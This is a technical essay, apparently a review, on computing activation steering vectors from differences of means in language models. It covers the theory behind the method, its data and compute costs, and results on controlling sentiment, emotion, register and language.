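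Training a classifier for longer can make this worse. If the groups are equally large and the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient training on the usual loss moves the weights exactly along Δ. Later steps turn them towards Σ⁻¹Δ. Im and Li likewise find that the first step gives a direction close to the ideal steering vector, and that later steps may deviate a lot from it, especially when there are few examples.

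Im and Li also steered Llama 2 with both kinds of vector. The mean difference was more accurate for all seven behaviours, scoring 62% to 90%, against 36% to 82% for the classifier. The gap was largest for self-awareness (80% against 36%) and smallest, at 8 points, for corrigibility and wealth seeking. Direction may not explain the whole gap, because they scaled the classifier's vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it, and their own illustration shows that this can make the vector much too short. They tried multipliers only up to 3, which may not have been enough to compensate.

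### Two arguments for the mean difference

The theorem by Im and Li, that the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between steered and target activations, rests on few assumptions. It requires finite means but no normal distributions, no shared covariance and no linear features. For a pair of texts whose activations differ by d, the average squared distance splits into two parts:

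mean |d − v|² = |mean(d) − v|² + mean |d − mean(d)|²

The first part is zero when v is the mean difference. The second doesn't depend on v, so no fixed vector can reduce it. For the joyful and angry texts in the earlier worked example, paired in the order of the table, steering lowers the average squared distance from 16 to 6. The remaining 6 is there because the two pairs have different difference vectors.

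*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours and found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

The theorem also implies that λ should be 1, since with any other value the average misses the target. Yet Im and Li chose the best of six multipliers for each method, and Konen and colleagues' examples also use values other than 1. Matching the average activation of the target texts is evidently not quite the same as making the model write in their style.

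In *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal*, Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, considers which direction is safest to use when nobody knows how the model detects a property. Suppose the model scores an activation for joy with a linear formula, β·a + α, whose weights β are unknown. The labels may be noisy, and the model's concept of joy may only partly match the labellers'. Belrose assumes the model's score predicts the labels better than any constant guess. Error can be measured with any convex loss that never rises as a joyful text's score increases and never falls as a non-joyful text's score increases. Nearly all classification losses in use meet this condition.

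Under these assumptions, β·Δ must be positive. If it weren't, joyful texts would on average score no higher than the rest. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with its group's average wouldn't increase the loss. Replacing both averages with the overall average wouldn't increase it either, because the joyful texts' score would rise or stay the same, and the others' would fall or stay the same. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the assumption.

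Adding Δ therefore always raises the model's score for joy. Adding any direction not parallel to Δ lowers the score for some β that fits the assumption. In the example with Δ = (1, 1), suppose the weights β in the joy score are proportional to (−1, 2). Adding Δ raises the score, since −1 + 2 = 1, but adding the classifier's direction, (1, 0.25), lowers it, since −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect, so the increase at any given λ could be too small to have a visible effect. It also applies to every linear score that predicts the labels better than a constant, including scores for unwanted properties. For example, if the model has a linear score for talk of delicious meals, and that score helps to predict praise in Yelp reviews, adding the Yelp vector must raise it too.

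Belrose wanted to explain earlier findings, including the same group's result that neutralising the mean-difference direction is both necessary and sufficient to hide a two-valued property from every linear classifier. Belrose also mentions evidence that this direction is unusually good at identifying properties of texts unlike those used to compute it, but leaves the reason as an open problem. The (1, 1) example can't explain it, because the mean difference is the weaker classifier there.

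### Where linearity breaks down

Neither argument shows that a model responds linearly to an added vector. Im and Li's theorem doesn't cover the later layers, and Belrose assumes a linear score.

The normalisation step before each block is one source of nonlinearity. It rescales the stream, so the block responds mainly to the stream's direction. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector has length 2, at right angles to it. Adding the vector turns the activation by 11 degrees at λ = 1, 45 degrees at λ = 5 and 76 degrees at λ = 20. No λ can turn it by more than 90 degrees, and as λ grows, the original activation makes up an ever smaller share of what the block receives. So intensity can scale with length only while the added vector is fairly short. This may be part of why strong steering ruins text.

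Some researchers therefore rotate the activation towards the steering vector without changing the activation's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle* reports that this approach, combined with a few other tricks, improves steering quality on several benchmarks. The post then tests whether the length needs to stay exactly constant.

Some properties don't have a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, reports circular representations, such as a ring for the days of the week. Moving the model's activations along such a circle changed its output predictably, so the model does use the circle. A difference of means can't produce this movement, because if a user pairs each day with the next one, both groups contain the same seven days and the mean difference is zero. Sentiment and formality look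 more like scales than circles, but a style could still need different shifts for different texts.

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* constructs a simple classification task in which adding a fixed vector is not enough. The paper instead proposes adding a vector that depends linearly on the current activation. This works better when steering requires a more complex change, but it needs more data than a fixed vector on easy tasks.

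Several directions can also produce the same behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors computed from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which the vectors are all at right angles to one another yet produce very similar behaviour.

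This alone doesn't refute the hypothesis. If the model reads a property with weights β, adding any vector u with a positive β·u will increase the property's score, and many orthogonal vectors can meet that condition. But 800 orthogonal vectors can't all point close to β. If they overlap with it equally, each must be at least 28 times as long as a vector along β to have the same effect. So if all 800 work at ordinary lengths, a single linear score is unlikely to explain the result.

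### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He tests Olah's two claims separately, using vectors trained by gradient descent on common language models. The training raises the probability of example answers and penalises shifts in the model's predictions (KL regularisation). One of the four tasks is to write with negative sentiment, and another language model judges whether the steered model did. Hewitt used positive sentiment in related work but switched to negative because the model's answers tend to be slightly positive anyway.

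The first experiment trains a single direction v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards the first task alone, adding α₂v towards the second alone, and so on. A longer vector therefore produces a different property, whereas it would produce more of the same property if scaling only changed intensity.

In the second experiment, he trains two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. If the vectors' effects added, the sum would steer the model toward the first two tasks together, just as adding a vector for cheerfulness to one for Shakespearean English should produce cheerful Shakespearean English.

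Such results are possible because the later layers contain many non-linear steps. For example, a unit in a feedforward block may respond very little until its input passes a threshold. Suppose a vector pushes one unit past its threshold at λ = 1 and a second unit at λ = 2, and the second unit cancels the effect of the first. The output will then show the first unit's effect at λ = 1 and the second's at λ = 2. Gradient training can adjust thousands of entries in the vector, which gives it many ways to find directions like this.

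Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. But he objects to relying on linearity to understand or control a model. He recommends assuming that the network may respond to any intervention in a complex way, and evaluating each intervention thoroughly.

### Are computed vectors more natural?

Hewitt addresses the objection that gradient training found artificial directions that the model never uses. He sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural. He argues that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are strange too, and that trained vectors steer better anyway. He asks those who think naturalness matters to define it and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

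David Africa makes the opposing case in *Some intuitions on steering vectors* (2026). According to Hewitt, Africa argues that difference-of-means vectors should work, partly because they are in some sense natural. Hewitt sees some merit in this intuition, but doubts that adding such a vector necessarily changes the model in a natural way.

Hewitt is right that an average can be unlike anything it summarises. For example, the activations (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) all have length 3, but their average, (1, 1, 1), has length 1.7 and lies far from each of them. This is less of a problem for steering than it seems, because the program adds the difference between two averages to a real activation, which preserves what is particular to that activation, instead of replacing it with an average.

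The derivation with shared covariance suggests one possible definition of naturalness. If the two groups have the same spread, adding Δ to activations from one group gives activations distributed like those of the other, so the later layers receive the kind of input they already process when reading real text. Training a vector only to produce certain outputs doesn't guarantee this. But the guarantee for Δ holds only at λ = 1 and for texts like those in the collection, and it weakens as the spreads of the two groups diverge. Many models are steered outside these conditions.

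Another result suggests a less sharp distinction between natural and unnatural vectors. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering vectors affect a model's refusal of requests and found that different steering methods, applied at the same layer, work through interchangeable circuits, meaning sets of components that can stand in for one another. The result so far covers only refusal, but if it holds more widely, a vector's origin may matter less than its effect on later layers.

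Hewitt's experiments show that linearity is not a general rule, so we can't rely on it to predict how a computed vector will behave at a new strength or in combination with another. The experiments are not evidence that computed vectors commonly switch from one task to another, because Hewitt used training to find directions that do this, whereas a difference of means would do it only by accident.

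The direct evidence on computed vectors is more favourable to scaling, at least over a moderate range. When Im and Li subtracted their vectors to steer away from each behaviour, the mean difference again worked better than the alternatives on every dataset. This result fits the hypothesis, under which reversing a vector's sign should reverse its effect. The evidence for adding vectors together is weaker. Hewitt cites two studies, from 2024 and 2026, in which it was difficult to steer reliably for several concepts at once, although both also found ways to improve the results. A user who adds a joy vector to a Shakespeare vector therefore has reason to check the output for both styles, even if each vector works well alone.

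## What texts and how much computation does the method need?

Researchers have computed steering vectors from as little as one pair of prompts and as much as half a million reviews.

| Source | Texts |
|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 1 pair of prompts |
| *Representation Engineering* | usually 5 to 128 pairs |
| Panickssery and colleagues | hundreds of pairs per behaviour |
| Konen and colleagues, emotions | about 5,000 comments across six emotions |
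| Konen and colleagues, Shakespeare | 18,395 sentences in each of two styles |
| Konen and colleagues, Yelp | 542,000 reviews, positive and negative |

The differences mostly seem to reflect what data was available. For emotions, Konen and colleagues used GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, but kept only comments that clearly matched one of six basic emotions. This left them with less than 1% as many texts as they had for sentiment.

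### When the vector stops moving

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how quickly a steering vector stabilises as examples are added. The study used multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviours and recorded activations at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For each behaviour, it computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. It then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared their vectors with the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

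For most behaviours the similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. A similarity of 0.95 still leaves an angle of 18 degrees between the vectors. The study concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviours and used 250 in its other experiments.

These figures are slightly too favourable, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A "subset" of all 500 would score exactly 1, however noisy the reference was. A rough calculation can correct for this. Let r be the average squared distance between a single pair's difference and the mean difference, divided by the squared length of the mean difference. The noise in an average of n pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and in thousands of dimensions it lies almost at right angles to the vector. The cosine similarity between the vector from n pairs and the one from an unlimited supply is therefore about

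1 / √(1 + r/n)

If the n pairs are among the N pairs used to compute the reference, the formula uses 1/n − 1/N instead of 1/n. A behaviour that just reaches 0.95 with 150 of the 500 pairs has an r of about 23. Compared with a reference computed from unlimited pairs, the same 150 pairs would score 0.93. Reaching 0.95 against that reference would take about 210 pairs, and reaching 0.99 would take about 1,140.

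The value of r varies between behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that vectors for more steerable behaviours settle on a direction after fewer texts, because their individual activation differences point in similar directions. So if a vector keeps changing direction as the user adds texts, it may also steer unreliably.

Anyone can test this on their own collection by splitting it at random into two halves and computing a vector from each. The noise in the halves is independent, so the two vectors should have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + r/n), where n is now the size of one half. If that similarity is 0.9, the vector from the whole collection should have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the vector from an unlimited supply of texts. The test needs no extra forward passes if the activations were saved.

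Ordinary style collections probably need more texts than the multiple-choice sets, because two unrelated reviews have no shared question that cancels out. Suppose an entry of the activations has variance σ² across texts, and a share ρ of that variance comes from content that both members of a matched pair have in common. The variance of the mean difference is then

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.8, 200 matched pairs give as precise a vector as 1,000 unmatched texts in each style. Averaging over all the tokens of a long text removes some of the noise before the texts are compared. A few hundred texts per style is a reasonable start, and the split-half test shows whether to add more.

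### What else enters the vector

A vector that no longer changes as texts are added can still capture unwanted features, because adding texts removes only chance differences between the two sets. The Yelp vector was computed from by far the most texts, yet it still pulled the answer about family life towards food. Konen and colleagues report that Yelp vectors often seem to have this bias. In another of their examples, the model was asked for a holiday anecdote and steered towards positive sentiment at λ = 1, and it described a trip to the beach that included "tasting all the delicious food".

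In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a difference-of-means vector can mix concepts. Their target texts were answers to medical research questions, and their contrast set was Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. They used the resulting vector to steer two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 128 general instructions. For each instruction, GPT-5.4-nano named the most prominent concept that the steering had introduced.

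In one case the concepts included immune signalling, mouse models, scientific studies and the fuel that cars burn in heavy traffic. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured this variety by converting the concept names into vectors with a text-embedding model and averaging the cosine similarity between them. The average was only 0.14 to 0.21, depending on the model and layer, so the same vector brought out different things in different contexts. This collection is an extreme case because it differs from its contrast set in subject as well as manner, but many style collections have the same problem to a lesser degree.

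### Matching the content

The most direct remedy is to use texts with the same content on both sides. A user who has only labeled texts can at least balance the topics. Suppose 80% of joyful comments and 40% of the others are about food. The user can remove this imbalance by subtracting the averages separately within food comments and within the rest, then averaging the two differences. Balancing topics would help little with the Yelp vector, because nearly all of the reviews are about restaurants.

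Parallel texts, such as the Shakespeare collection, go further by pairing each line with a modern version, so the subject should cancel. Yet the Shakespeare vector still seems to change what the model talks about. Asked to define happiness and steered with λ = 1.6, the model wrote that the soul "duly commends itself to the Lord". The modern version of a line about God presumably mentions God too, so the religious content probably doesn't come from a difference in subject between the paired texts. More likely, the model learned to associate old-fashioned English with religious writing, and pairing can't remove that association.

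Parallel collections are rare, but the user can ask the model to write a plain version of each text. The user then runs both versions through the model without the instruction and subtracts the plain version's activations from the original's. The content stays roughly the same, but the vector will also contain whatever else distinguishes human writing from the model's, such as typing errors. This may even help when imitating an author, because the steered answer starts out in the model's own style. If the model writes both versions, as in the experiments by Hundia and colleagues, the difference between human and model writing cancels. The vector then represents the model's version of the style, which could be exaggerated.

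Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that short synthetic pairs gave a more effective direction for reducing repetition than a small model's real outputs did. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) automatically constructs contrasts for single words, which, unlike styles, have no natural pair of opposite answers. Its prompts are lists of clues that evoke a word without naming it.

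### Changing the model instead of the text

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, avoid parallel texts by running the same text through two versions of the model. For formality, the method works as follows:

1. Train one LoRA on formal texts and another on informal texts, which can be about different things. The loss pulls together the model's representations of texts in the same style and pushes apart those of texts in different styles.
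2. Run each text through the model with and without the LoRA for its style. Average the feedforward outputs over the answer's tokens and subtract. Reverse the sign of the informal differences.
3. Keep only the part of each difference that lies along the first eight principal components, then take the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Outliers affect it less than they affect a mean.
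4. Scale the result to length 1 and add a multiple of it at several layers.

The main experiment steers explanations towards more complex or simpler content. GPT-4.1 rates the difficulty of each answer from 1 to 10. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Method | Steered towards complex | Steered towards simple |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition, last token | 5.37 | 4.18 |
| Contrastive activation addition, average over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 |
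| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 |
| Causal-Steer, simple texts only | 8.40 | 2.80 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging over tokens, which needs no LoRA. The rest of the method adds 0.42 points in one direction and 0.08 in the other. The gain is larger for formality. For formal answers, Causal-Steer scores 8.61 against 6.83 for the averaged vector, and its fluency is also much better (8.66 against 6.25). For informal answers, the two methods perform almost equally.

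It's less clear that the method removes unwanted content. The loss rewards anything that distinguishes the two collections, so if the formal texts are mostly about finance, the LoRA can learn finance too. Wang, Yao and Chen describe a similar problem in a rival method that blends two fine-tuned models. That method's answers were about 100 tokens long, like its training texts, while other methods produced about 500. Causal-Steer's answers scored 9.75 for relevance when steered towards complexity, but the averaged vector's scored 9.53. The averaged vector apparently caused little drift, so this is a weak test of whether Causal-Steer removes it.

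The version trained only on simple texts may be more useful in practice because it needs no contrast set, and reversing its vector still makes answers more complex. But both versions require training a LoRA first, so they lose the main computational advantage of a computed vector.

### Taking a mixed vector apart

Hiramatsu and colleagues instead try to separate the difference into its parts. They use 8,192 questions with answers from each collection, four fifths of them for training. For each token in the target answers, the program searches the contrast set, one batch at a time, for the token with the most similar activation and subtracts that activation. This is meant to remove what the two tokens share and leave mainly the difference in context.

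They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learns to rebuild each difference as a sum of about four vectors from a fixed set of 16. For activations with 4,096 entries, it has about 131,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the language model. To find out what each vector does, the researchers steer with it and have GPT-5.4 describe how the answers change. A group of language models then selects the vectors that are relevant and distinct.

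For the medical texts, two to four vectors remained after selection for each combination of model and layer. One introduced terms from cell signalling, and another introduced medical treatments and procedures. The vectors produced more consistent concepts than the plain difference of means did, with average similarities of 0.33 to 0.46. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to randomly chosen single differences and found that it explained some of this gain, though the autoencoder still did better in most settings. They also tried singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis and needs no gradient training. It found some similar directions, along with less relevant ones such as climate change.

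Once the user has found an unwanted direction, the program can subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along it, as was done when neutral texts were used to clean emotion vectors. The researchers tested this on a vector computed from unsafe and safe answers, which contained a direction for refusing requests that worked against the rest of the vector. Removing that direction raised a score for compliance with harmful requests from 0.06 to 0.35 in one setting, but by at most 0.07 in the other three. The same operation could remove a food direction from a sentiment vector, but the results would be similarly uncertain.

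The selection poses a further difficulty for style vectors because it is meant to find specific, nameable concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues mention subtle shifts of style and tone among the things it filters out. Someone who wants a style vector would have to keep those shifts and discard the topics. This may be harder, because a judge can recognise "medical treatment" in an answer more easily than a slight change of tone.

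### Doing without labelled texts

A model's weights already contain many possible steering vectors. Each feedforward block has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result back to the stream. A program can add this output vector directly, just like a computed style vector. Obtaining it requires no texts or recorded activations.

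Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows research programme. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the words their output vectors make more likely. The selected vectors steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

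The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), addresses the usual objection to using single neurons, that they respond to many unrelated things, by examining what they add to the stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make the choice of layer less critical.

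These results are promising for behaviours that some neuron represents, but we can infer less from them about an author's manner, which probably combines many small habits. The *Neuron Persona Library* gives an idea of how many neurons a user might have to search. It pushes each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and prompts the model with "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 4%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. One reply was "I am a smallpox virus." The pushes were strong, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, and the library tests only this question.

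Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, computes a vector from a few words describing a behaviour by reversing a tool that translates activations into words. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, this worked very well for writing in capitals and for a strange manner of speaking. It was brittle for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture, which would include many literary styles.

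*Steerable by Design* (2026) computes a vector by comparing a one-sentence description of a concept with descriptions of the model's internal units. This vector had a cosine similarity of 0.03 with the difference-of-means vector for the same concept. Using an encoder trained on other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41, about what five pairs would achieve for the behaviour with r = 23. A vector with low similarity may still steer well, but the description is a poor substitute for examples if the aim is to recover the difference-of-means vector.

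A method that learns directions from unlabelled text can still need labels later. Large sparse autoencoders learn thousands of directions this way, and each one is a possible steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that such directions can steer almost as well as LoRA on AxBench, a steering benchmark, but they used a supervised procedure to select and label the directions. A user without labelled texts therefore still needs some way to recognise the right direction.

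### The cost of computing a vector

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum. This leaves out some of the work of attention, which is small for short texts. For 2,000 texts of 100 tokens each and a model with 8 billion parameters, the total is

2,000 × 100 × 2 × 8×10⁹ = 3.2×10¹⁵ operations

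A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second takes 32 seconds to do this. If the program only needs to record the activations at layer 20 of 32, it can stop there and skip more than a third of the work. Averaging and subtracting take almost no time.

Real programs are often slower. If the Yelp reviews average 20 tokens, running all 542,000 through a 7-billion-parameter model should take about 25 minutes at the same rate. Konen and colleagues needed up to 8 hours per collection on one A100 card. Training vectors took them much longer, at 100 hours or more for far fewer texts. Processing texts in small batches and writing activations to disk can both keep a card from running at full speed.

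A vector with 4,096 entries at 16 bits each takes 8 kilobytes of storage, and one for each of 32 layers takes 262 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself. The program needs only a running sum and a count for each label to compute the averages, so it can discard each text's activations after adding them to the sum. Keeping the activations is useful for the split-half test and for ranking layers. With one pooled vector per layer, 2,000 texts take about half a gigabyte, but the whole Yelp collection would take about 147 gigabytes on Alpaca-7B.

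Using the vector takes even less computation. Once the program has multiplied the vector by λ, adding it at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with about 16 billion operations for the rest of the model.

### The cost of finding good settings

Choosing the layer and strength often takes more computation than computing the vector. The full sweep by Hundia and colleagues had 110 combinations, and their tests of free-form answers used 32 prompts, which makes 3,520 answers for each behaviour and model. The table assumes that each answer has 200 tokens and that the judge is also an 8-billion-parameter model, which reads 500 tokens per answer, including its instructions.

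| Step | Operations | Time at 10¹⁴ per second |
|---|---|---|
| Record 2,000 texts | 3.2×10¹⁵ | 32 seconds |
| Generate 3,520 answers | 1.1×10¹⁶ | 1.9 minutes |
| Judge 3,520 answers | 2.8×10¹⁶ | 4.7 minutes |

Under these assumptions, the search takes about 12 times as much computation as the recording. The gap in running time is usually wider, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but generates an answer one token at a time. Researchers also tend to use a larger judge and pay for it by the token. Here the judge would read 1.76 million tokens. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ reduces the number of answers to 480.

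Steering several layers at once makes the search even larger. Wang, Yao and Chen tested all 351 blocks of consecutive layers among 26 positions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and repeated the runs. The middle to late layers gave the best results, and they chose layers 18 to 23. Blocks that began at the first layer did worst, with heavy penalties for text that collapsed into repetition.

Without labelled texts, the search can take up an even larger share of the computation. The *Neuron Persona Library* generated 1.89 million replies, because it retried incoherent ones at lower steering strengths. If every reply had reached the 160-token limit, generating them would have taken about 4.8×10¹⁸ operations, or 13 hours at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Recording the 2,000 texts takes about 1/1,500 as many operations.

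## How well do computed vectors control style, and when do they fail?

Computed vectors can change the tone of a model's answers enough for both classifiers and human readers to detect. Most of the evidence concerns sentiment and emotion, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the target emotion and the topic.

### Opinions and facts

Konen and colleagues gave Alpaca-7B 99 prompts. Fifty were factual questions, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 allowed for opinion or description, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" They steered the answers at different strengths and scored them with existing classifiers. They measured sentiment with VADER, a program that rates text using a list of positive and negative words and a few rules. They measured the six emotions with a neural network that gives each emotion a probability.

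On the subjective prompts, steering raised the scores for the target sentiment or emotion, and it worked better for positive sentiment than for negative. It could also change the substance of an answer. When asked how to respond to a rude customer, the model apologised and thanked the customer for raising the problem if it was steered towards joy, but wrote "I cannot allow you to speak to me in this manner" if it was steered towards anger.

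The scores hardly changed on the factual prompts. Konen and colleagues welcome this because a neutral tone suits a factual question. The scores may have stayed flat simply because an answer like "Leonardo da Vinci" has no words that could express joy or anger. The classifiers measured only tone, so the result doesn't show that the facts stayed correct.

For comparison, the researchers left the model unsteered and added the sentence "Write the answer in a positive manner", or the equivalent for another style, to the prompt. This barely changed the sentiment scores on average but affected the emotion scores much more. Alpaca-7B follows instructions poorly by current standards, so we can't infer much from this comparison about how well prompting would work on a newer model.

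High classifier scores don't guarantee good text either. An answer that only repeats "great" gets a very positive score from VADER, because every word in it is positive. So even if scores keep rising with λ, some of the answers may be unreadable.

### What human readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues instead collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 native English speakers, using the same kind of vector to steer an uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B. Each participant read answers to one of 19 prompts, steered towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They rated each answer from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for how easy it was to understand.

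The table shows the average rating for the target emotion without steering and at the highest strength. The last three columns give effect sizes (partial η²), which range from 0 to 1. Each is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Emotion rated | Rating at λ = 0 | Rating at λ = 0.35 | Effect of target emotion | Effect of λ | Interaction |
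|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Among the effect sizes for disgust, the "effect of target emotion" measures how much the disgust ratings depend on which of the six vectors the program added. The "effect of λ" measures how much the ratings change with steering strength, averaged over all six vectors, including the one for joy. A user wants to know whether raising λ changes the disgust ratings differently when disgust is the target, and the interaction comes closest to measuring that. By that measure, disgust was the easiest emotion to control, followed by fear.

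The choice of target emotion had its largest effect on the joy rating, slightly larger than on disgust, although steering toward joy raised that rating by only 1.3 points. The unsteered answers were already fairly joyful, so the vectors for unpleasant emotions could lower the joy rating a lot, which probably accounts for much of the effect. With steering toward joy, the rating peaked at 4.63 when λ was 0.30, then fell at higher values.

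Steering towards surprise failed, possibly because surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, so surprised comments may have little else in common for averaging to capture. Readers also disagreed more about surprise. The average rating of ten readers had a reliability of 0.28 for surprise, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the other five emotions, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The amount of data can't explain the failure, because the collection had 5,839 surprised comments and only 814 fearful ones.

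The vectors weren't very selective among the unpleasant emotions. Texts steered towards anger also seemed more disgusted and sadder to readers, and texts steered towards fear seemed sadder. This may be due more to overlap between the emotions than to a fault in the vectors, since angry texts often express disgust.

The strongest steering also made the text harder to understand. Steering strength explained more of the variation in comprehensibility (0.488) than in any of the emotion ratings. For most emotions, the text stayed comprehensible until λ reached about 0.15 or 0.2 and then became less so, while for joy and sadness comprehensibility declined only slightly. Diallo and colleagues therefore chose a λ of about 0.15. The ratings at 0.35 in the table overstate what a user can get in practice, because many of those texts were hard to follow.

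An automatic emotion classifier mostly agreed with the readers. Across the eight strengths, its average scores correlated with the readers' averages at 0.97 or higher for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. This supports the trends in the classifier-based results from Alpaca-7B, but a single score is weak evidence, because the classifier went close to its maximum for disgust and fear while the readers' averages never passed 5 out of 7.

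The study probably favours the method. The researchers picked this variant of Llama 3 because it steered better than the standard model in preliminary tests. They also didn't test prompting for comparison, so the ratings can't show whether a simple instruction would have worked as well.

### Register, and a change of language

Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, steer towards a conversational register, which is closer than emotion to what linguists mean by style. They had another language model, Mistral Large 2, rewrite each of 157 passages from English podcasts twice, once in a formal style and once in an exaggeratedly cheerful style they call "jolly". They then computed vectors for the conversational and jolly styles from the matched passages.

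The vectors were added at every layer of Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on English and Finnish, and each activation was then rescaled to its original length. The model answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Mistral Large 2 then compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the one closer to the intended style. It judged every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

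| Style | Language of the answers | Steered answer wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | English | 92% | 7% |
| Conversational | Finnish | 83% | 12% |
| Jolly | English | 98% | 1% |
| Jolly | Finnish | 96% | 3% |

The jolly style carried over to Finnish almost completely, with exclamation marks and emoji, even though the vectors came only from English texts. The conversational style carried over less well and sometimes damaged the Finnish grammar. This difference makes sense because cheerfulness has a Finnish counterpart, while a style that depends on idioms such as "gonna" and "you know" has no exact one.

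A win means only that the steered answer was closer to the style, perhaps by a small margin. The same model wrote the jolly examples and judged the results, so its judgments may have favored its own version of jolliness. The range of usable strengths was also narrow. The conversational vector gave natural answers at 0.05, but at 0.07 one answer about astrology got stuck repeating "you're gonna". The text before the loop included an assurance that the Sun's position at birth affects personality.

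Leino and Karlgren measured such errors only in a second experiment, in which they made the model answer English questions in Finnish. They computed the vector from 997 sentences and their translations. The judge rated the answers from 1 to 4 for fluency in Finnish and for correctness.

| Method | Finnish fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| English question, no control | 1.03 | 2.80 |
| Finnish question, no control | 3.89 | 2.79 |
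| English question, instruction to answer in Finnish | 3.06 | 2.66 |
| English question, vector averaged over tokens | 3.67 | 2.47 |
| English question, vector from last token | 3.19 | 2.60 |

The averaged vector produced much better Finnish than the instruction did, but the answers were less correct. Translations have almost identical content, so leftover subject matter can't easily explain the drop in correctness. The vector may still carry something besides language, as Leino and Karlgren suggest, or the shift may disturb the model's other computations. A vector computed from only one translation pair did carry over subject matter. The pair was about printers, and the model explained ink cartridges in fluent Finnish when asked why veins look blue.

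### What extra strength costs

Summaries are good for measuring such damage because a reader can check them against the source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, readability, toxicity and topic. For each of the first three, they recorded activations at the last token of 100 pairs of synthetic texts. Other research found that the last token is a poor place to record, so averaging over tokens might have given better results.

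All the properties except toxicity responded well. For readability, GPT-5-mini rated 250 summaries at each strength on three scales from 0 to 1, with positive λ steering towards simpler language:

| λ | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
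| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
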